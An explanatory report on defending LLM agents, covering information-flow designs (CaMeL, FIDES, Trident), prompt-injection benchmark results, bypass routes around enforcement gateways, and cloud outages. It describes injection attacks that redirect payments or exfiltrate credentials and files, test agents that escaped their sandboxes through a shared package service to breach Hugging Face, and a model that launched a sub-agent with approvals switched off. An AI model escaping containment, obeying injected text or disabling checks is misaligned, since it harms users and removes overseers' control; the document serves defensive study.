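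*The LLMbda Calculus* also describes a gap in the guarantee. When a CaMeL program fails, the privileged model writes another, and what it writes depends on the error message. This retry loop runs outside the interpreter that checks policies, and each new program starts with no record that the error message influenced it. CaMeL censors error messages to limit this influence but can't guarantee that this is enough. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that CaMeL trusts the initial request completely, and that attackers can still manipulate the text it shows to users or learn secrets from side effects such as timing.

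Giving each agent its own copy of CaMeL does not protect a group of agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) shows that one agent can insert a value from a tool into the plain-language instruction it writes for another. The second agent then treats any untrusted text in that value as part of a trusted request. The paper proposes a shared interpreter that passes such values separately from the instruction and preserves the record of their source.

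CaMeL also applies its policies to one call at a time, so they don't naturally express rules about a whole run, such as a limit on total payments. *CaMeLoT* (2026) proposes checking the program against such rules before running it. This check could include liveness properties, such as a requirement that a confirmation follow every payment, which a monitor that only blocks calls can't enforce.

### Labels that spread until everything is restricted

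Information-flow control can also protect agents that make up their plan as they go. In a design by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, every piece of data has a label for integrity, either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and another for confidentiality. New data takes the combination of the labels of everything that went into it, written ⊔. For integrity, a single untrusted ingredient is enough:

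T ⊔ U = U

For confidentiality, a label can list who may read the data. When data from several sources is combined, the new label lists only the readers who appear on every source's label. If finance and legal may read a contract, and finance and personnel may read a salary table, only finance may read a summary of both.

Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy. One rule permits a consequential action, such as a payment, only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision. Another permits a message only if all its recipients are allowed to read the data in it.

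Labels accumulate, a problem researchers call label creep. Once the orchestrator has read one invoice, its whole context is untrusted, and the rule blocks every later payment, even those unrelated to the invoice. Lists of permitted readers shrink in the same way until a message can go to nobody. In an ordinary program, a condition's effect ends with the block of code that depends on it. An agent that chooses each step after reading the last result has no such end point, as *Trident* notes, so the restrictions last for the rest of the task.

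Costa and colleagues at Microsoft designed a system named FIDES to limit how much untrusted text reaches the planner. When a tool returns data that would worsen the context's label, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can have a quarantined model process the contents. It can also query them for a restricted answer, such as whether an email contains an invoice. A yes or no from an untrusted email is still untrusted, but it carries only one bit, so a policy may allow it to influence the planner. If the planner needs the full text, it can open the variable, but its context then becomes untrusted.

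The table gives the share of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed without any attack. The ordinary planner reads all tool results directly.

| Tasks | Ordinary planner, no checks | Ordinary planner with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

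The fall from the first column of results to the next shows the effect of label creep. Travel was unaffected because the policy allowed many travel tools to run after the agent had read untrusted text. FIDES recovered part of the loss elsewhere, and did better with o1, a reasoning model that handled the variables more skilfully. Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary planner and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either. The tested version did not include the restricted answers, so these figures don't measure how well those work.

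Many of the remaining failures were intended. For example, some banking tasks ask the agent to read a bill and do what it says, which the policy exists to prevent. Costa and colleagues distinguish tasks where the agent can choose its steps without reading the data from tasks where it can't. Forwarding three emails to a colleague is the first kind, and hidden variables handle it well. Checking the emails for a meeting request and setting up the meeting is the second kind.

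The guarantee covers direct copying of data but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. Pandey and colleagues demonstrated this kind of leak with a scheduling assistant. Costa and colleagues decided against a stricter guarantee because it would forbid almost any visible action after the agent had read something secret.

Human approval can also relieve label creep. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, an extension of FIDES that gives the planner the policies so that it can try to avoid breaking them. The planner can also ask a person to vouch for a piece of data. If an email lists ten jobs, the person can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. On AgentDojo, Prudentia reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES. But a person who approves an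 email also approves any injected instruction they overlooked in it.

### Trident: plan, data and policy in separate models

*Trident* (November 2026) focuses on tasks whose plan depends on what the agent reads. In its main example, a manager forwards a caterer's email with an invoice and some other requests, and the user tells the agent to take care of them. A program written in advance can't do this, because nobody knows the steps yet. An unprotected agent can, but it may also act on an injected line saying the caterer's bank details have changed.

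Trident divides the work among three models, none of which it trusts:

- The policy model writes the rules for the task before any model reads the email. It sees only the user's request, the tool descriptions and the administrator's permanent rules. Here it might allow one payment of up to $5,000 to an account in the company's vendor records.
- The data model reads the email but has no tools and can't change the rules. It fills in forms whose fields are set in advance.
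- The planner chooses the steps. It sees answers from short fixed lists, such as yes or no, while free text and amounts stay sealed behind names.

A monitor made of ordinary code checks everything the three models produce. When the planner looks up the caterer in the vendor records, the monitor enters the account number from those records in the payment rule. The account number in the email is untrusted, so no payment can go to it. If a call breaks only the rules for this task, the monitor asks the user to approve it. If it breaks the administrator's rules, the monitor blocks it without asking.

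Trident does not label the planner's context. It measures how much the planner learns from untrusted text and stops when a budget runs out. An answer with *n* possible values costs log₂ *n* bits. Asking whether the email contains an invoice costs 1 bit, and asking which of three vendors sent it costs log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58. A separate budget covers success or failure messages that depend on hidden data. If the two budgets are β and σ bits, an attacker can produce at most

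2^(β + σ)

different runs, counting only what the planner sees and does. The proof holds the user's decisions and the models' random choices fixed, and the researchers checked it in Lean. With both budgets at zero, the attacker can't change the run at all, and with 3 bits in total there are at most eight possible runs.

For realistic tasks, the limit is much looser. On the researchers' own benchmark, the median run used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 bits of feedback, depending on the model. Even budgets of 19 and 5 bits allow 2²⁴ runs, almost 17 million. In the main experiments, the budgets were too large to stop anything, and the researchers attribute their results to the sealed text, the rules and human review.

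In one recorded run, the user wants to buy from the cheaper of two suppliers that can deliver by 10 October and to pay the account used in earlier transactions. One offer contains an attacker's note with a different account number. The planner queries the data model on whether each offer meets the deadline and receives a yes and a no, 1 bit each. Choosing the supplier among six past transactions takes another 2.8 bits. The planner then pays the account in that transaction, without having received the text of either offer. The note could have changed the answer about the deadline, but it could not have put its account number into the payment.

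### Results on the same tasks

The Trident paper compares Trident with CaMeL and FIDES on AgentDojo and on its own benchmark, ReplanInject. In 43 of ReplanInject's 45 tasks, part of the plan depends on text that contains the attack. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1, with every request for approval granted.

| Design | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | ReplanInject tasks completed under attack | ReplanInject attacks that succeeded | Cost per ReplanInject run |
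|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.5% | 34.1% | 20.2% | 68.1% | $0.013 |
| CaMeL | 42.3% | 0% | 9.8% | 0% | $0.063 |
| FIDES | 25.8% | 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.1% | $0.032 |
| FIDES with approvals | 50.5% | 3.1% | 36.6% | 6.5% | $0.038 |
| Trident | 68.0% | 0.1% | 54.2% | 4.1% | $0.102 |

CaMeL and FIDES without approvals were the most secure but completed very few of the ReplanInject tasks. In 574 of CaMeL's 1,215 runs on those tasks, the policy blocked a call that contained nothing from the attacker, because the call depended on untrusted data. Trident completed far more tasks but cost almost eight times as much as no defence. Its failures seldom came from hiding text from the planner. The researchers read 48 failed runs and found only one in which the planner needed the hidden text. In most of the others, a model had picked the wrong record, answered incorrectly or stopped too early, so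 better models should help.

Trident's low attack success rate depends partly on users refusing malicious actions. No ReplanInject attack succeeded if the user refused every approval request that showed the attacker's call, and the researchers estimate a success rate of at most 0.6% if the user wrongly approves one in ten of them. Users saw about one approval request per run, mostly for legitimate actions, which may teach them to approve by habit. The most effective attack designed for Trident presented the attacker's value as a correction to something the user had asked for, and it succeeded in 10% of runs when every approval request was granted.

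The comparison comes from one competitor, and its figures for FIDES are lower than those of Costa and colleagues, who used different models. The results also depend heavily on the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the unprotected agent resisted every AgentDojo attack and completed 86.6% of the tasks, so on that benchmark CaMeL lost almost half the tasks for no measured gain. On ReplanInject, 12.9% of attacks succeeded against the same model without a defence, and FIDES with approvals completed 75.2% of tasks, compared with 64.4% for Trident. The researchers avoided the newest models because these are trained to resist such attacks, and a defence's benefit can't be measured when no attack succeeds without it. No one has tested how much the designs help against an attacker as strong as the one Kurakin and colleagues built.

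Trident also worked in a small multi-agent test, in which a coordinator handed subtasks to specialists. Without a defence, 36.7% of the attacks succeeded, and injected text reached the coordinator in 17 of 90 runs. With Trident, 1.1% succeeded. In the one run where injected text appeared to get through, the matching words were dates from the user's own request.

### False values in permitted fields

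These designs control where text can go, but they don't check whether it is true. An inflated bill from a listed vendor still gets through, as it would at the gateway, because no trusted record contains the right amount and the payment rule only sets a maximum. In the example with the two suppliers, a firm that lied about its delivery date would win the order with a single bit. Trident calls this kind of manipulation branch steering, and its budgets limit how often it can happen but not how much damage one false answer does.

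Sealing can even make false values harder to notice. Wang and Mannby found that strong models corrected a misled agent's report whenever they also received the original source. A sealed planner never receives the source, so the only model that reads the invoice is the one an attacker can most easily deceive. The company could have a second quarantined model extract the same values, then compare the two results. This would catch some reading mistakes, but not a false amount printed clearly on the invoice.

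Some requests depend so heavily on untrusted text that no rule can protect them. If the user says "do what Jane's email says", an injected instruction in that email looks the same as a genuine one. On ReplanInject's three tasks of this type, 13.9% to 27.8% of the attacks on Trident succeeded when every request was approved. The policy model can turn a more specific request, such as paying Jane's caterer up to $2,500, into a rule.

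### Rules that drop out of the context

Keeping hostile text out of the planner's context is no help if the company's own instructions get lost from it. A model can read only a limited number of tokens at once. During a long task, the surrounding software therefore cuts or summarises the history before each call to the model. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, studies what this does to rules. Suppose the finance director tells the orchestrator in the morning not to pay the paper supplier until a missing delivery arrives. After sixty more invoices, one of three things may have happened:

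- The software has dropped the instruction to make room.
- A summary has weakened it to "there was a question about a delivery", which no longer forbids anything.
- The wording has survived, but "the supplier" now seems to refer to a different company.

All of this can happen without an injection. Very long invoices from a stranger could cause it, and so could ordinary work. The space for history is also smaller than the model's advertised context limit, because the standing instructions, tool descriptions, current request and answer all count toward that limit.

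Santos-Grueiro tested several ways of shortening the history on simulated workloads. No rules disappeared as long as everything fitted. Cutting old text or keeping a running summary lost active rules in 7 of 10 tests under moderate overload and in all 10 under severe overload. The default methods of the simulated systems failed in 3 and 4 of 10. Methods that reserved space for the rules kept them every time. In replays of real recordings from two agent frameworks, rules survived if they were stored with the system's protected instructions, but not reliably if they were in the ordinary conversation.

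The recordings did not exceed their limits until Santos-Grueiro added pressure, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in practice. The model also never proposed an unsafe action in 90 trials, so an agent won't necessarily break a rule just because the rule is missing. A model may avoid deleting important files without a rule against it, but it can't infer that the company is in dispute with its paper supplier.

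Santos-Grueiro recommends storing rules separately from the conversation, checking before each call that they all fit in the model's context window, and stopping if they don't. Software should also enforce the rules it can check whenever an action is taken, whether or not those rules are still in the model's context. The finance director would therefore do better to mark the dispute in the vendor's record, which the policy engine checks before every payment, than to mention it to the orchestrator.

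## Paths around the enforcement point

Marking the dispute in the vendor's record stops a payment only if the payment goes through the gateway. This is the first premise of the guarantee, complete mediation. It depends on the rest of the company's systems as well as on the gateway, because one forgotten copy of the bank password is enough to break it. In systems built from several agents, the gaps fall into six classes:

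| Gap | Example in the invoice system |
|---|---|
| Credentials that work without the gateway | An old script contains a bank password, and an agent can read the script |
| Permitted tools with unexpected side effects | The tool for viewing invoices also loads images from the web, so it can send data out |
| Shared services that act on an agent's behalf | A reporting service takes requests from any agent and has its own access to the bank |
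| Messages between agents that nobody checks | The reader sends the orchestrator a supplier's whole file when it needs only the amount |
| Sub-agents created at run time | The orchestrator starts a helper that has no sidecar |
| Agents nobody registered | The sales department runs an agent with its own bank login |

### Traffic that sidecars miss

Operators of large applications faced this problem before agents existed. Many of them use a service mesh, which puts a proxy, called a sidecar, beside each program to encrypt and control its traffic. Istio, a widely used mesh, redirects a program's traffic through its sidecar, but Istio's *Security Best Practices* lists traffic that bypasses it. Istio redirects only TCP, so UDP and ICMP packets go past the sidecar, and operators can also exempt particular ports. Domain name lookups usually travel over UDP, so this kind of sidecar would have missed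 the lookup that carried secret keys out of Claude Code.

A program also shares its network and process space with its sidecar, so an attacker who takes over the program may be able to remove the redirection or replace the sidecar. Istio's developers therefore promise only that a program can't bypass *another* program's sidecar. Istio's *Security Model* states that the mesh redirects all incoming TCP traffic to the sidecar but doesn't guarantee this for outgoing traffic. A sidecar in front of the bank tool can thus check what arrives there, but one beside the payment agent may miss some of what the agent sends.

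The sidecars that Tran and colleagues propose mainly filter what agents send, but Istio doesn't guarantee that sidecars control outgoing traffic. Their design therefore needs a barrier that the agent can't alter. Istio's newer "ambient" mode provides one by running a proxy for the whole machine, outside the program's reach. Operators can also send all outgoing traffic through a separate egress gateway and use network rules to block other routes. Istio has a setting that limits programs to declared services, but describes it as "best-effort" and warns against treating it as a security boundary. According to a vendor's guide, *Best Practices for Secure Istio Deployment with Gloo Mesh Core*, one cloud service was vulnerable partly because its operators had assumed that sidecars worked as a firewall for outgoing traffic.

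Some requests go through the proxy and still escape the rules because the proxy and the program behind it interpret the same address differently. For example, a rule may block one spelling of a file's address while the program accepts another. Jing's disguised commands worked similarly. Operators can have the proxy convert addresses to a standard form before checking them. They can also deny requests by default, so that a mismatch blocks a legitimate request instead of letting a forbidden one through.

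### Programs that run without admission

Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, has a central server that receives requests to start or change them. The server applies admission checks and keeps an audit log. The Kubernetes documentation lists four ways around these controls:

- Each machine has a local manager that can start programs from a folder on that machine. If such a program fails the admission check, the manager doesn't register it with the central server, but the program still runs.
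- The local manager also accepts commands directly. These commands skip the admission checks and don't appear in the audit log. One permission that looks read-only is enough to run commands in any program on the machine.
- A database stores the state of the whole system. Any certificate that it trusts usually gives full access, even if an operator issued the certificate only for health checks.
- Anyone who can reach the software that runs containers, the packages in which programs run, can start new ones without asking the central server.

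In each case, the component reached through the central server can also act without it. The remedy is to restrict access to the local folder, the local manager and the certificates. An agent platform has the same weakness if it refuses to register an agent but doesn't stop the agent from running. Refusing registration works only if an unregistered agent can't get credentials or reach the network.

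### Credentials within reach and approved destinations

*How we contain Claude across products* describes several gaps that Anthropic found in its own agents. In one exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but also asked it to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repetitions. Defences against injected text didn't help, because the request came from the user. The attack would have failed if the agent had been unable to read the credentials or contact unknown addresses. Claude Cowork, an assistant that works on a user's files inside a virtual machine, keeps the user's credentials outside the machine. The machine gets a single-session token, which administrators can revoke without affecting the user's login.

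In another case, an attack went through an approved address. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own service, so its proxy allowed traffic there, but that service also accepts file uploads from any Anthropic customer. Hidden instructions in a document led Claude to upload the user's files to an attacker's account, and the proxy let the upload through. Anthropic concluded that approving a destination grants access to every function available there. The proxy now passes only requests that carry the session's own token. It runs inside the virtual machine because the service can't tell Claude Cowork's requests apart from other customers' requests. Like a sidecar, it therefore works only if the agent's code can't alter it.

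The invoice gateway avoids this mistake by checking the receiving account as well as whether the request goes to the bank. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) gives a similar example in which a gym's agent had permissions that specified which service it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on. It recommends tying each permission to a person, an action, a resource and a condition.

A check can also come too late. Claude Code used to read a project's settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the project, and those settings could run code. Anthropic received three reports of flaws of this kind between mid-2025 and January 2026, and fixed them by processing the settings only after the user answered. Anthropic also observed that the virtual machines and sandboxes, which many attackers had tested over the years, proved dependable, while the proxy it had written itself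 failed.

### Leaks between agents

A gateway to the outside doesn't inspect messages between agents. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how much sensitive information passes through these messages, using 1,000 tasks in healthcare, finance, law and company administration. Each task came with a file of typically 29 sensitive facts, of which the agents needed about 3. For example, to schedule an appointment, an agent needs the patient's name and preferred times but not the diagnosis. An unneeded fact counted as a leak if it appeared in the final answer, in a message between agents or in their shared memory.

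Five models ran the tasks, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker, which gave 4,979 usable pairs of runs.

| Where an unneeded fact appeared | Single agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Message between agents | – | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | – | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

Using two agents made the final answers cleaner but increased the share of runs with a leak somewhere. A leak occurred in 68.9% of the runs, and in 41.7% of the runs the leak was internal and the final answer was clean. An audit of final answers would therefore miss about 61% of the runs with a leak (41.7 / 68.9). The paper gives the missed share as 41.7%, but that is a share of all runs. The pattern held for every model, although the rates differed widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked in 28.1% of its internal messages and 3.3% of its final answers, while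 Mistral Large leaked in 96.2% and 47.5%.

Agents leaked information mainly because they passed on more than the recipient needed, not because of attacks. They leaked through messages in 69.3% of the runs without an attack and in 66.3% of those with the strongest attacks. Most of the leaks were paraphrases, such as a statement that a patient is being treated for diabetes instead of the diagnostic code, so a search for exact values would miss them. The researchers used a language model to detect these paraphrases, and an expert agreed with 94 of 100 sampled detections.

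Common defences worked only on text they had access to. In a smaller test without attacks, a filter on final answers reduced leaks in those answers from 48% to 1%, but internal leaks stayed at 31%. El Yagoubi and colleagues then built an interceptor that removed unneeded facts from messages and shared memory. In 120 tasks, it reduced internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4% but lowered task completion from 78.6% to 73.9%. When they banned all sharing of sensitive data between agents in another 50 tasks, completion fell to between 35% and 65%. A company therefore needs to set rules for what each agent should receive, which is harder than blocking every sensitive field.

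An unneeded fact in an internal message is not necessarily a breach, because no outsider learns it if the company trusts both agents and protects their logs. Privacy laws that require companies to minimise data may still apply. The study used only two agents, and its models are now old. It measures how much an attacker could collect from one compromised agent or a poorly protected log, not how often that happens.

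### Helpers created during a task

An orchestrator may create sub-agents that nobody planned for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that started a second agent session with approval checks switched off, although it could have done the job with them on. If a company attaches enforcement to each agent when an administrator registers it, an unplanned sub-agent starts without enforcement.

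CoSAI's rule for delegation is that authority must narrow at each step and never grow. If a parent agent may take the actions in set *P*, its helper must receive a set *C* ⊆ *P*. For invoices, this rule is necessary but not sufficient. An orchestrator with a daily limit of $5,000 could start ten helpers, each with the same limit, and together they could pay out $50,000 a day, although none would have more authority than its parent. To prevent this, the helpers must share their parent's running total. The gateway can arrange this if it issues each helper's credentials itself and records which agent requested them.

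Anthropic also warns that if the parent agent trusts a sub-agent's answer more than it would trust the original page, an attacker who deceives the sub-agent gains that extra trust.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environments. They broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. No human directed them to do this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were mainly looking for answers to their test problems, many of which no OpenAI model had ever solved.

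Each agent ran in a sandbox without internet access, and OpenAI intended the runs to be independent. But the sandboxes could all reach a shared service that supplied software packages, and this service could reach the internet. The agents used it to leave each other messages and send requests to the internet. They also exploited previously unknown flaws in it. When OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July and resumed the tests, the agents found new ways to message each other and reach the internet.

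OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool had already raised an alert on 27 June, and that staff traced it to the agents' message board but decided the test didn't need to stop.

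### Whether outside controls can hold a capable model

The incident strengthened the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will find a weakness in whatever confines it. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), extends the concern to ordinary companies. Agents in separate sandboxes changed each other's behaviour through a shared store of packages, and a hostile instruction could spread in the same way between personal assistants that share email, chat and documents. A company can take a package service away from its agents, but an assistant without email or documents is of little use. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes the conclusion of a test of GPT-5.6-Cyber that an ordinary virtual machine can't hold a modern agent skilled at hacking, because the machine has "simply too much attack surface". Even support for a display adds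 code that an agent might exploit.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the isolation failed because it didn't meet known conditions. The package service could send requests that no monitor had approved, so mediation was incomplete. Many runs could read from and write to it, so information could flow between them. It also gave agents far more access than they needed to install packages. On this view, the incident shows that containment has to cover shared services and indirect routes, not that containment is impossible.

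The diagnosis is convincing because engineers could have found these gaps in advance. A list of everything the sandboxes could reach would have included the package service. Any store that several runs can read and write is a channel between them. The route to the internet also resembles SDN teleportation, in which a controller carried packets around a firewall. Researchers had described that technique ten years earlier.

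The reply is weaker as a prediction. After any escape, someone can name a principle that the system violated, so no incident could count against the position. Engineers need to meet the conditions before an agent tests them, and whether they can depends on how much the agent can reach. The payment agent needs only a gateway that accepts a few fields, and if it can't run code, it has few means of attack. A company can check a system like that thoroughly. A research agent that writes and runs programs needs storage, computing power and software packages, and the services that supply them contain a lot of code. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents still found previously unknown flaws in the package service. Because the isolation depended on that service, the service was part of the trusted computing base, but it was far too large for the complete analysis that Anderson required.

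Complete mediation is therefore a realistic goal for a narrow agent. With a broad agent, defenders can close every known route and still not know whether each service on a permitted route can resist an attacker as skilled as the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that such resistance is hard to establish for large, general-purpose services. Defenders can use capable models too, and OpenAI is building automated tests in which its models attack its own isolation.

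The model's behaviour also affects how often the outer controls face an attack. In a test after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. This reduction doesn't rule out attacks, but it is valuable when the controls have unknown flaws.

### Testing coverage

A company can test the first premise before an attack, starting with the network. If the rules deny all outgoing traffic except to the gateway, a test program in the payment agent's environment should fail to reach the bank, the web and any other internal service. The test should cover every protocol, since a rule for TCP leaves the others open. It should also include connections that were already open when the rules changed, because Istio warns that new network rules may not affect them. The company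 also has to check what the permitted services can reach in turn. A direct test of OpenAI's sandboxes would have shown no internet access.

The next test concerns credentials. The gateway should issue short-lived credentials for each task, and the bank should refuse them if they arrive by another route. To find forgotten copies of the main bank credential, the company can replace it and give the new one only to the gateway. If the sales department's agent then stops working, it had been reaching the bank without going through the gateway. This test can interrupt legitimate work, so the company should run it at a quiet time.

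An inventory of agents shows whose traffic and credentials to test. It can't come only from the control plane's register, which omits agents that nobody registered. In Kubernetes, an attacker can hide a locally started program from the central server by giving it an invalid label, and then only tools on the machine itself can find it. The company therefore needs to compare the register with the programs running on its machines, the logins its services have accepted and the bills from its model providers. Strong isolation makes this harder. Anthropic's customers found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine, and administrators have to collect its event logs afterwards instead of watching live.

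The most direct evidence comes from comparing the gateway's log with the bank's own records. Let *G* be the payments that the gateway allowed and *B* the payments on the bank statement. If mediation is complete, then

*B* ⊆ *G*

and any payment in *B* but not in *G* went around the gateway. Suppose the gateway allowed 40 payments in a day and the statement lists 40. The totals agree, but one allowed payment may have failed while another reached the bank by a different route. The gateway should therefore give each payment a unique reference, so that the company can match them one by one. The agents must not be able to edit either record.

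This comparison finds a bypass only after the money has left, and only if the resource keeps its own log. Copying a file may leave no record, and the commands sent directly to Kubernetes machines don't appear in the Kubernetes audit log. The comparison also misses harm done through the gateway. When Claude uploaded files to the attacker's account, the request went through the proxy to an approved destination, so the two records could have matched.

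The company has no outside record, such as a bank statement, to check messages between agents against. It can instead plant a unique marker in one agent's data and search for it elsewhere. Anthropic did this after staff discussed a working attack prompt in a chat channel that some of its agents could read. Finding the marker proves that a channel exists, but not finding it proves little, because exact markers accounted for only 8% of the leaks that El Yagoubi and colleagues detected. The company also has to restrict who can read agents' logs, because in a sample of 100 tasks per model, the logs contained unneeded sensitive facts even more often than the data the agents sent to outside tools.

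Someone also has to act on the results. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alerts are false. In the invoice system, the bank credential should likewise be suspended when a payment has no match in the gateway's log, until someone explains the payment.

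## Outages and compromise of the central controller

The company can stop all payments with one change because only the gateway holds the bank credential. For the same reason, a fault in the gateway or in the policy engine behind it can stop every payment, and an attacker who takes over the gateway can make any payment the bank will accept. Cloud providers have years of experience with this kind of outage. Users of a popular AI gateway suffered this kind of compromise twice in 2026.

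### Static stability

AWS's *Static stability using Availability Zones* defines a statically stable system as one that keeps doing what it was already doing when something it depends on fails, even if it receives no updates. The paper's main example is EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual servers. EC2's control plane launches new servers, which involves finding a physical machine, creating credentials and installing network rules. The data plane runs the existing servers and routes their packets. Each physical machine has a local copy of the routing information it needs, so a control plane failure prevents launches but doesn't disconnect running servers.

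AWS recommends this separation partly because control planes have more components and so fail more often. One drawback is that a service spread over three sites needs 50% more servers than its normal load requires if it must survive the loss of one site without launching anything. Another is that a machine cut off from the control plane doesn't learn about new servers or security rules. That is usually acceptable for routing packets, but a payment system could miss the removal of a fraudulent vendor.

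Ethane was not statically stable for new connections, because its switches needed a decision from the controller for each one. The sidecars that Tran and colleagues propose would be, since they already have their rules when a request arrives. The invoice system's static stability depends on where the policy engine runs. If the gateway calls a remote engine for each payment, an engine outage stops payments, but a gateway with its own copy of the engine and the rules can keep processing them.

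### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

A local copy doesn't help if it contains a mistake. Google Cloud uses a component called Service Control to check requests against quotas and other policies. Each region runs its own Service Control with its own database of policies. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's incident report, which gives the following sequence:

1. On 29 May, Google added code for a new quota check and rolled it out region by region. No existing policy used the check, so the faulty part of the code never ran during the rollout.
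2. At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database. The system copied it to every region within seconds.
3. Service Control read the blank fields, met an error that the new code didn't handle, and crashed. It crashed again each time it restarted.
4. Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the check after 40, when regions began to recover. The large us-central1 region took up to 2 hours 40 minutes, because the restarting programs all queried the same database at once and overloaded it.

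In a shorter notice, Google (2025) said the outage lasted three hours in total and affected about 70 cloud products, including identity management and access to Gemini models, as well as Gmail, Docs and Meet. Servers that customers were already running kept working. The outage also took down Google's status page, so customers waited about an hour for the first announcement.

Google had rolled out the code in stages, but not the policy that activated it. Two weeks without trouble in any region showed only that the code was harmless while dormant. Google said that a feature flag, which turns on a new function for a few projects at a time, would have allowed it to catch the error during testing. It now plans to copy such policy data in stages, with time to detect problems.

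A company with twenty payment gateways could do the same by sending each new version of the rules to one gateway first, and to the others after an hour of normal payments. This would reveal a crash or a sudden rise in refusals, but probably not a rule that allowed too much. Each gateway should also keep the previous version and return to it if the new one causes errors, because static stability would otherwise keep the faulty version in use.

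### Amazon's us-east-1 region, 19–20 October 2025

Amazon's outage began in the system that maintains the network address of DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. One program, the Planner, regularly writes plans that list the machines behind the address. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, run independently at separate sites and apply the plans. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how two Enactors interfered with each other:

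1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, and then ran into unusual delays.
2. The second applied a much newer plan and began to delete old ones.
3. The first, still relying on its earlier check, overwrote the new plan with its old one.
4. The second deleted that old plan, which was now the active one. This left the address empty and the automation unable to repair it.

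Engineers restored the address after 2 hours 37 minutes, but the whole disruption lasted about 14.5 hours. Existing EC2 servers stayed healthy throughout, as they should in a statically stable design. New ones failed to launch because the system that manages the physical machines had lost contact with many of them. It tried to reconnect to them all but fell behind, and had to start over as its attempts timed out. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers reduced the incoming work and restarted parts of the system.

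Most of the damage stayed in one region, but some customers elsewhere couldn't sign in to the AWS console. Redshift customers in every region temporarily couldn't query their data warehouses with ordinary user credentials, because a defect made Redshift look up their groups in us-east-1. Regions are therefore not fully separate if they depend on one region for identity.

Some Redshift clusters in us-east-1 were unavailable for longer, into the early hours of 21 October. When their machines' credentials expired, the software tried to replace the machines but couldn't launch new ones. Security engineers recommend short-lived credentials because a stolen one soon stops working, but a system that can't renew its credentials is statically stable only until they expire.

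A similar race could restore a vendor that the finance department had removed. If a slow update to version 31 of the rules finishes after the update to version 32, it may overwrite the newer list. The gateway should compare version numbers in the same operation that replaces the rules, and reject any lower number. It should also reject an unexpectedly empty file. An empty vendor list would block every payment, and an empty list of disputes would allow payments that the company wanted to stop.

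### Failing closed or open, action by action

When the policy engine doesn't respond, a gateway can fail closed and block the request, or fail open and allow it. Google's remedy after its June 2025 outage was to have Service Control fail open, so it could still serve requests when a check broke. Failing open is sensible for quota checks, since a missed check usually means some excess use. If permission checks failed open, an attacker could bypass the rules by crashing or flooding the engine, as attackers could flood SDN controllers.

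Whether to pay or hold bills during an outage also depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose holding a genuine $1,200 bill incurs a $24 late fee, while paying a fraudulent one loses the full $1,200. Paying bills unchecked is cheaper only if fewer than about 2% of them are fraudulent (24 / 1,200). The company can't rely on its usual fraud rate here, because an attacker who can cause the outage can send fraudulent bills at the same time.

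A single setting for the whole invoice system would suit few of its actions:

| Action | If the policy engine gives no answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice and compare it with the order | Continue | Nothing leaves the company, and staff can repeat the work |
| Pay a listed vendor within the daily limit | Continue for a limited time on the gateway's own copy of the rules, if it can still update the day's total; otherwise hold | Most delays are cheap, but the company may not get the money back |
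| Pay an unusually large bill | Hold | The finance director has to confirm it anyway |
| Email a supplier | Hold | Nobody can recall the message |
| Add a vendor or raise the limit | Refuse | The change would affect every later payment |
| Remove a vendor or suspend the bank credential | Carry out through a separate route | An emergency stop must not depend on the part that failed |

If the company runs two gateways and they lose contact, neither can check how much the other has paid, so each could pay up to the full $5,000 limit. Giving each gateway a fixed share of $2,500 in advance keeps the total within the limit, but one may then reject a genuine bill while the other still has money left.

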